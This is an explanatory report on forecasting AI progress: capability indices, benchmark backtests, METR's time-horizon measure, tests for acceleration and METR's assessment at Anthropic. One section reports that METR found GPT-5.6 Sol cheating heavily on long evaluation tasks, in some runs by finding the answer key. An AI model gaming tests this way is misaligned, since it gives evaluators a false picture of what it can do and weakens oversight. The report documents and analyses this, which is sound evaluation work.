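Suppose the best model today has C = 150, and a benchmark has D = 158 and a made-up slope of 0.15. The exponent is 0.15 × (150 − 158) = −1.2, which gives an expected score of 23%.

Next, the forecaster must guess how fast C will rise. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 by definition. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. That is a rise of 24 points in about 15 months, or roughly 19 a year, and it was above the trend that held before Astra. If the forecaster expects a slower year and adds 15 points, the exponent becomes 1.05 and the predicted score is 74%. If C rises by 28 points instead, the predicted score is 95%.

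The first 15 points of capability thus add 51 points to the score, while the next 13 add only 21. A forecaster who is unsure about C should therefore be most unsure about the score in the middle of the curve. This table shows what happens if the forecast of C is wrong by 5 points in either direction:

| Forecast of C | Score if C is 5 lower | Expected score | Score if C is 5 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
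| 140 | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 165 | 57% | 74% | 86% |
| 178 | 90% | 95% | 98% |

An error of this size is easy to make. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, with a range from 146.6 to 152.6. The model had already been released, so this range doesn't include the uncertainty of forecasting next year's growth.

Near the top of the curve, a small change in the score threshold can shift the forecast date by months. Going from 95% to 98% takes about 6 points of capability, or five months at 15 points a year. A few faulty test questions could make 98% impossible to reach.

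When scores are near zero, the main problem is that the benchmark's slope is unknown. If the best model scores 2%, it could be 19 capability points short of a 50% score (with ARC-AGI's slope) or 49 points short (with WeirdML's). At 15 points a year, models would reach 50% in about 15 months with the first slope and 39 months with the second. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make its forecasts for them too pessimistic.

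Forecasters have even less to work with when nobody has run a benchmark yet. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave GPT-5 written descriptions of tests and asked it to predict the scores of two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On results published in 2025, its predictions were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the overall mean. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two versions of a test would be harder. Such comparisons may be enough for a forecaster to choose an existing benchmark as a guide to the new one's difficulty.

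Forecasters can also adjust for a developer's specialities. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability implied, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. If the next record is likely to come from Anthropic, the forecast for a coding benchmark should be somewhat higher than the formula gives.

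The method still assumes that capability will keep growing at its past rate. Ho and colleagues tested this by fitting the trend only to models from before September 2024 and extending it forward. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just after the cutoff. They had chosen the cutoff to be as unfavourable as possible, so the small miss is encouraging, though it is only one test.

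### Two other ways to rank models

Before Epoch AI built its index, researchers used other summary measures, such as the first principal component of a table of scores. This is a weighted total of each model's scores, with the weights chosen to make the total vary as much as possible from model to model. If all the tests rise and fall together, this total captures most of the information in the table. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that it explained about 80% of the variation in their data.

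The component has two disadvantages compared with the index. The standard calculation requires every model to have been tested on every benchmark. The component is also a linear function of the scores, so it stops rising once all of its benchmarks are saturated, whereas harder tests can be added to the index without changing its scale.

The other measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same S-curve with an opponent in place of a test. A model rated 400 points above another should win about ten times as often as it loses. Almost every public model has a rating, and the ratings never saturate because there is always another model to beat. But a rating is only meaningful relative to the other models in the pool. People may also prefer an answer for its tone or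 layout, which has little to do with whether the model can repair software.

In practice the two measures agree fairly well. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, found that variation in one accounted for 74% of the variation in the other. They then tested how useful each was for forecasting.

### Six methods and what they predicted

The researchers used six methods to predict a benchmark score, each starting from either a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it. Two methods fit an S-curve directly from date or computing to the score. The other four first fit a straight line from date or computing to either the first principal component or the Elo rating, and then fit an S-curve from that number to the score.

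The team was interested in the best models rather than typical ones, so it fitted the straight line only to frontier models. For release dates, these are the models that no earlier model had beaten. It fitted the S-curve in the second step to all models, assuming that strong and weak models follow the same curve. The two-step method can beat a direct forecast, probably because it fits the S-curve to dozens of models, while a direct forecast has to fit the whole curve to a handful of frontier models.

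To compare the methods, the team ran a backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks. It sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. It fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next one, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and finally used three groups to predict the fourth. This expanding-window design ensures that a method never sees the future it is supposed to predict. The table shows the typical error for frontier models in percentage points (technically the root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses more heavily):

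| Intermediate step | Starting from computing | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting the principal component from the date, and then the score from the principal component, worked best, with an error of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the principal component with Elo gave an error of 0.095, and using the date alone gave 0.125. For record-holding models, the date stands in for everything that developers improve over time, including methods they keep secret. But in a separate test on all 38 models, not just the best ones, the date was the worst of the measures tried.

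Forecasts a year ahead would probably have larger errors than these. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and each period contained few frontier models, so the ranking of the methods could easily change with more data.

#### The forecasts for January 2026

The team then applied the Elo method to three tests of AI agents, because Elo ratings were available for nearly every model. The tests were SWE-bench Verified, the hacking test Cybench, and RE-Bench, which tests AI research. For the first two, the researchers ran 17 models in a simple harness limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, a setup they called low elicitation. Their high-elicitation forecast also used the best published scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their harness but 62.2% in the best public one.

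| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (an expert scores 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 was 80.9%, about 6 points below the 87% forecast. That is a good result for a forecast made almost a year in advance, and the error is smaller than the typical error in the backtest. The researchers had instead warned that their forecast might be too low, because their method ignored reasoning models.

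Faulty tasks may explain the miss. The researchers assumed that a perfect model would score 100%, but the real ceiling may be about 84%. They may therefore have been more accurate about the models' abilities than about the test. An 84% ceiling would also undermine their prediction that the best score would reach 90% around March 2026. Their 95% range for that date, October 2025 to September 2027, left almost no room for the possibility that no model could legitimately score 90%.

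The 54% forecast can't be checked against leaderboard scores, because it applies to the team's own limited harness. To check it, someone would have to run the newer models in that harness. Low-elicitation forecasts often have this problem, because few people have a reason to keep testing new models in an old harness.

The 66% forecast for Cybench deserves less confidence than the one for SWE-bench. It is only 11 points above the low-elicitation figure, a small gap that the researchers attribute to how little effort anyone had put into getting good results on Cybench. A forecast based on low-effort attempts will be too low once people try harder. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench can't show whether 66% was right, because it came from a different test eight months later. A fair comparison would use the best Cybench score published by January 2026, with the same number of attempts per task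 as the scores used to make the forecast.

### Training compute as a predictor

Computing power used to be the natural starting point for a forecast. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) showed that a language model's ability to predict text improves smoothly and regularly as developers increase its size and training data. Developers could therefore estimate how well a large model would predict text before they paid to train it. A forecaster still has to use that estimate to work out how well the model will solve problems, which is harder.

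Owen (2024) tried to forecast scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues' summary, compute predicted the average score well but not the scores on individual tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used principal components, which they found rose steadily with the logarithm of compute within a model family. Their approach needs test results from a family before it can predict the scores of that family's larger models. It also ignores improvements in methods between families, so it would underestimate the scores of later ones.

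Ho and colleagues measured how much those better methods contribute. They assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, k shows how much extra computing helps, and b represents the quality of the methods. Within a single family the methods stay the same, so the researchers could estimate k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. They got an average of 0.168. For frontier models, b then rose by about 0.3 a year, which is more than half of the total yearly improvement of 0.55. Put another way, developers needed about six times less computing each year to reach the same capability. The estimate is very rough, as the three families gave answers ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50.

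A forecast based on compute alone will therefore go out of date, faster for some subjects than others. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size would exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, this score rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems between the oldest and newest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%. Small models can apparently learn to reason well, but they have less room to store facts.

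Knowing how much compute a model used still helped a little. Across all six benchmarks, the team's curves missed their 98% target by 2.2 percentage points on average, while a version that ignored compute missed by 3.6. This is mildly encouraging for forecasters who can't find out a model's compute.

Outsiders are usually in that position. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates for their final forecasts because most leading developers no longer disclose training compute. OpenAI gave a GPU count for Astra, but it is of limited use without knowing how long the run lasted. A six-month run uses three times as much compute as a two-month run on the same machines. With k at 0.168, a factor of three corresponds to about 0.18 units of capability, or four months of progress at the usual rate.

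The larger gap may be that the older formulas include only initial training, leaving out reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while it answers. Two models with identical initial training can now perform very differently. Even if a developer published its initial training compute, outsiders would still have to guess the rest.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

All of these methods assume that progress is smooth, but results reported in 2022 seemed to contradict this. Srivastava and colleagues found that models suddenly got much better at some BIG-Bench tasks as they grew. Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent", meaning that larger models had them and smaller ones did not. If the most important abilities appear this suddenly, a trend fitted to smaller models could give no warning of them.

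Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps depend heavily on how researchers score the task. If a problem takes ten independent steps and earns credit only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Steady improvement in per-step accuracy therefore appears as almost no progress followed by a leap when researchers plot only the share of problems solved.

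This is a strong argument against the idea that the ability came from nowhere, but the leap still matters. An attacker who gets nine steps out of ten right still fails to break in, so for the defender the danger does arrive quickly. It makes sense to forecast from a measure that gives partial credit, then work out what the forecast implies for complete success. ExploitBench's step-by-step scoring makes this possible.

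The dispute also affects which questions a forecaster should expect to answer well. The average score on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks can rise smoothly even if success on each task comes suddenly, provided the tasks are first solved at different times. This fits Owen's finding that average scores are easier to predict than individual ones. A forecaster can therefore give a fairly narrow range for a whole benchmark but needs a much wider one for a single task.

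An S-curve forecast can fail badly when scores across a whole benchmark rise at once, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Suppose a forecaster had started from a score of about 1% in March 2026, used the slope of the original ARC-AGI and expected capability to rise by 10 points in six months. The formula would have given about 8% for September, but Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. A 10-point rise would produce that score only if the slope were about 0.5, more than twice ARC-AGI's. The games may be closely matched enough in difficulty to produce such a steep slope, or developers may have trained their models for this kind of puzzle. The forecaster could not have used scores near zero to tell which to expect.

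## Forecasting the length of task a model can complete

An employer who hears that the best model will gain 15 points on a capability index next year can't tell which work it will be able to do. METR's time horizon is easier to understand because it expresses ability in hours of human work. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours. It's easy to misread this as how long the model works, but when it succeeds it usually finishes several times faster than the person would.

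### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial testing tool by rewriting parts of it for a GPU takes about eight hours.

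The team first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. It recorded more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Failed attempts don't count, although about half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed. Counting them as evidence that a task takes longer would increase the measured lengths.

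The team then ran each model about eight times on each task and recorded whether it passed. It fitted the same kind of S-curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, but with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task and p is the chance that the model completes it. The fit finds the two numbers that best match the model's results: h, the length at which p is 50%, and β, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon follows from the same two numbers:

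80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, which gives an 80% time horizon of roughly 70 minutes. The fitted curve predicts these success rates:

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The final step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's time horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. It doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240) between GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 in 2025, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together and leave the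 slope much the same.

### How the starting year changes the forecast

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
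| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The new tasks made recent progress look faster because they lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The trend since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models.

Starting the trend in 2019 covers a wide range of abilities, so an error in one model's horizon hardly affects the slope. But developers have changed how they train models since then, so the older models may be a poor guide to the current pace. Starting in 2024 avoids this problem but leaves very few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven for 2024 and early 2025, and had little confidence in the resulting trend.

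A forecaster can turn any of these doubling times into a date by starting from the latest measured model. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses a work week of 40 hours, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000 as milestones. Starting from Opus 4.6 at 12 hours on 5 February 2026, the three doubling times give:

| Doubling time | 40 hours | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
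|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | January 2027 | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days | September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 89 days | July 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The choice of period moves the first milestone by six months and the last by more than two years. An error in the starting point matters less in long forecasts. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was six hours, every date is later by one doubling time, or three to six and a half months.

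Published ranges for such dates are usually too narrow. *The Customer Is the Builder* gets its ranges by resampling the models 10,000 times, which leaves out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of one month around mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. They warned that this range excluded most of their uncertainty, which came from future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work. The dates also depend on the shape of the curve. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that the AI Futures Project's model is very sensitive to how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing that setting alone can move its forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

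### Testing the trend on Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, and METR's January table gives it a horizon of 320 minutes. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. A forecaster could have predicted its horizon with

320 minutes × 2^(73 / doubling time)

Kwa and colleagues' original doubling time of 207 days gives a forecast horizon of about 6.8 hours. The faster trends, with doubling times of 131 and 89 days, give 7.8 and 9.4 hours. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put the horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, so all three forecasts were too low.

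The comparison isn't exact, because the figure for Opus 4.5 predates a correction to METR's calculation and the figure for Opus 4.6 includes it. METR's software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty on 3 March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the three forecasts would drop to 5.4, 6.3 and 7.5 hours, so the correction probably makes the miss larger.

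One model is weak evidence that the 89-day trend was the better forecast or that progress had sped up again, even though going from 320 minutes to 12 hours in 73 days implies a doubling time of about 62 days. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which just includes the later estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes). METR says comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because the same tasks affect both models, but it also said it had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

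A handful of tasks also had a large influence on the estimate for Opus 4.6. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them its horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, between the forecasts from the two slower trends. Removing them changes the horizons of most models by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop for Opus 4.6 comes from RE-Bench. On four of its AI research problems, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the gains are probably real. Even if they are, a forecaster can still doubt that a few research problems should decide which trend was right.

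A backtest against many later models, like the one in *The Customer Is the Builder*, would be better evidence. Such a backtest only works while METR's tasks are hard enough to measure those models.

### Why long horizons are so uncertain

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take four. The longest estimates are also likely to be too high, since overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR has little confidence in the adjustment. If METR has systematically overestimated the long tasks, the trend will also make progress in 2025 look too fast, because only recent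 models can complete them.

Failures on very easy tasks can *raise* a model's 50% horizon. METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. The fitted curve predicts that a strong model will pass almost every easy task, so a few failures flatten the whole curve, and with no tasks over 30 hours, there is little data to constrain it at long task lengths. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length and 80% at a longer one.

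These problems make the intervals wide. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model to be on trend. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, a difference equivalent to over nine months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. With a range that wide, almost any plausible new model would have been on trend.

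Difficulty may not rise steadily with human time either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. They let the data determine the shape of the curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, instead of assuming a straight line. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph. The new curve also predicted success on held-out tasks better than the straight line did.

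Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a plain ability score for each model, and after rescaling, these scores almost matched the horizons from the straight-line method. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of how fast models are improving, even where its task lengths are wrong. But forecasting when models will complete month-long tasks depends on whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks of 100 hours or more, and nobody knows whether it does.

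### What the hours leave out

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, and the people and models attempting them start with no background knowledge. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing conditions or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks than length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without changing the doubling time much. That is mildly reassuring for forecasts about real work, although even the messier half of the tasks was probably less messy than most jobs.

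How long a task takes a person also depends heavily on how well they know the work. When METR tried tasks from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' performance was consistent with the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon therefore resembles two hours of a new hire's work, which an experienced employee might finish in 20 minutes. Automatic scoring can overstate the models' ability too. METR's *Notes* includes a study of SWE-bench Verified in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

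Horizons can differ greatly for other kinds of work. METR found that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. AISI estimates separate horizons for hacking tasks. The measure may not apply to some work, because how long a task takes a person doesn't predict whether a model will succeed at it. METR found only a weak relationship between the two for questions about videos, and OpenAI found no relationship between the price of freelance programming jobs and its models' success at them.

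#### Half the time or four times in five

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more generally, with 83% of the sets of repeated runs giving the same result every time, compared with the 60% expected if the runs were independent. Trying again therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests. Someone who learns which tasks a model can do may get reliable work from it, but that takes experience or an easy way to check the results.

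The 80% horizon is more useful to people who can't check a model's work, and forecasting panels have predicted it too. In the original study, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon and doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. For Opus 4.6, it was about ten times shorter. The wider gap could mean that recent models have become less consistent on tasks of moderate length, but the curve's poor fit on easy tasks would also produce it. METR describes the whole curve with only two numbers, so it can't estimate the two horizons independently. Its alternative curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

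Even an 80% success rate is too low for work in which mistakes do serious harm. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than it has in total. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% were impossible, no model could reach 99%, and every model's measured horizon would be zero.

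### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limit of the tasks

METR (2026) already described the new tasks as nearly saturated in its February progress report. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the 89-day trend reaches that limit in mid-March and the 196-day trend reaches it by the end of April.

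In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. Some of the cheating occurred on the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, close to that of Opus 4.6. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours but removed the data for several long tasks. R&D World reports that the 71-hour estimate had an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (almost six working years). METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

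The choice of how to score cheated runs would change a forecaster's view of the trend. METR published its results 141 days after the release of Opus 4.6, when the three doubling times predict horizons of about 20, 25 and 36 hours. Sol falls behind even the slowest trend if cheated runs count as failures, but far ahead of the fastest if they are excluded. Counting them as successes is the hardest rule to defend, since a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the work. The other two rules are both reasonable, so a forecaster can conclude only that Sol's horizon was probably at least 11 hours. A result that depends this much on the scoring rule shouldn't enter a trend as a single point.

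METR hasn't extended the scale since then, as far as its public pages show. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described the graph as ending with Claude Mythos in May. *Notes*, which covers METR's less formal research and was current to 16 November, lists no newer horizon or longer set of tasks. The tracker had also skipped Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and METR doesn't promise to measure every important model. The answer to a question such as "Will METR report a horizon above 40 hours by June 2027?" therefore depends partly on whether METR builds longer tasks in time. The question should specify the success rate and how it resolves if METR publishes nothing.

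### Estimating task length without timing people

Timing people is slow and expensive, especially on long tasks. If five people each did a month-long task, they would need more than 800 hours in total, about a third of the time spent on all the attempts in the original study. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried to infer human time from the models' results instead.

Like Epoch AI, they used item response theory to estimate each model's ability, but they estimated a difficulty and a slope for each task instead of each benchmark. About half of the possible results were missing. The difficulties are in arbitrary units, as in Epoch AI's index.

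To convert the units into time, they fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's 170 original tasks, whose lengths were already known. The line explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by 2.26, so a task three units harder than a 10-minute one should take a person about 115 minutes. The line can also convert a model's ability into a 50% time horizon, because a model has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

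The team then checked the method on tasks it hadn't used to fit the line. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and twice the time the first human team took. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions followed human annotators' rough time categories better than the guesses GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made from descriptions. The Cybench result is weaker than it sounds, because the predictions explained only 45% of the variation in human times. They would distinguish a 20-minute task from a 5-hour one, but often not from a 40-minute one.

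BRIDGE found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure. But it put the horizon of the best models of late 2025 at about two hours, while METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5 was over five. The agreement on growth is useful because BRIDGE draws on other benchmarks, including office tasks and machine-learning competitions. The evidence is only partly independent, however, because BRIDGE relies on METR's timings to convert its results into hours and includes METR's results in its data. Any error in METR's long tasks carries over to BRIDGE, as does the assumption of a straight line, which Nguyen and Fithian found doesn't hold between 2 and 30 minutes.

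The method also needs models to succeed sometimes. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because the results couldn't show whether such a task was slightly too hard or far too hard. BRIDGE can extend METR's existing measurements to many more benchmarks with little extra work, but researchers would still have to time people on much longer tasks to find out whether a model that reaches "167 hours" can do a month's work.

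## Detecting a change in the pace of progress

Claude Opus 4.6 beat all three forecasts drawn from METR's earlier trend. After one such surprise, a forecaster has to decide whether progress has sped up or the model was just unusually good. The choice matters most for long-range forecasts, because an error in the pace grows over time, unlike an error in the starting level.

Suppose the best models have been gaining 15 points a year on a capability index, and a new one lands 6 points above the trend line. If the result was a fluke, the next few models will fall back to the line. If it was a lasting jump, they will stay about 6 points above it. If the pace has doubled, the gap will widen by 1.25 points a month and reach 21 points a year later. Measurement error makes these cases hard to tell apart at first. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3 points either way, so a forecaster needs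 at least three more months of data, and preferably several models, to tell a growing gap from a constant one.

### Testing for a break

A straight trend has the form y = a + bt, where t is time and b is the pace. A broken trend adds a second term that starts at some date t₀:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here c is the change in pace. Setting c to zero gives the straight line, so the broken line always fits past scores at least as well, even if the pace never changed. A fairer test is to fit both lines to the early scores and see which better predicts the later ones.

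The most thorough public test of this kind is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a finite date, on four measures. The measures are Epoch AI's own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. For its own index, Epoch AI ran an expanding-window backtest that started with scores up to June 2024, added one result at a time and predicted the following six months. It chose six months as the main test in advance, so it could not pick a forecast length that favoured a particular curve.

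On three of the four measures, an alternative predicted better than the straight line. The best predictor across those three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Developers also release models more often now, which can make progress look faster on a chart of record-holders. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with scores interpolated day by day to remove this effect and reached the same conclusions.

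On WeirdML V2, a straight line fit the data better than a trend with a change in pace. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at the restricted conditions that WeirdML tests. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a real change.

The study is better evidence that progress sped up than of how fast it will go next. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Curves with similar forecasts for six months ahead can differ enormously at five years. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

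### How soon a real break shows

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly an outsider could notice an acceleration. They simulated a world in which the pace of progress doubles on a known date and generated benchmark scores for the models in it. They then estimated the models' capabilities from those scores and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates, inferring the date of the bend from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a large enough factor.

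With moderate noise in the scores, a doubling in the pace of progress was detected within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and going from half the usual amount to four times as much made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little, with a fourfold speed-up detected only slightly sooner than a doubling. Outsiders will often need four to six months because they must also wait for a model to be released after its training ends.

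This speed comes with a high rate of false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling. In 100 such situations, all 20 real doublings would set off the alarm, but so would about 30 of the 80 cases without a change. An alarm should therefore raise the forecaster's probability from 20% to only about 40%.

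On real scores, the method found a break in April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 capability units a year before it and 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. This is just below the team's preset threshold of 2, so a forecaster who relied on the threshold would have concluded that the pace had not changed. It is better to treat the ratio as an estimate with a margin of error. The date is also uncertain, because the break comes about five months before the first reasoning models, which are its most likely cause.

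Both studies therefore point to faster progress from 2024. It is harder to tell whether the pace changed again in late 2025, partly because some of the evidence concerns models that only their developers can use.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

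According to METR's list of what it could see, quoted on the blog thezvi, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how much code its teams had written, staff surveys, and its history of improvements in training efficiency. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore relied heavily on numbers Anthropic had produced.

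The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's comparison: Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. Other ways of analysing the data give different answers:

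| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval reflects noise in the scores under one method of analysis. The range in the second row reflects different choices of method by METR, and its lower end is barely an acceleration. METR's overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and some of the staff who worked on the assessment disagreed with that judgement.

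The 1.4 is particularly important for anyone forecasting the whole field. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

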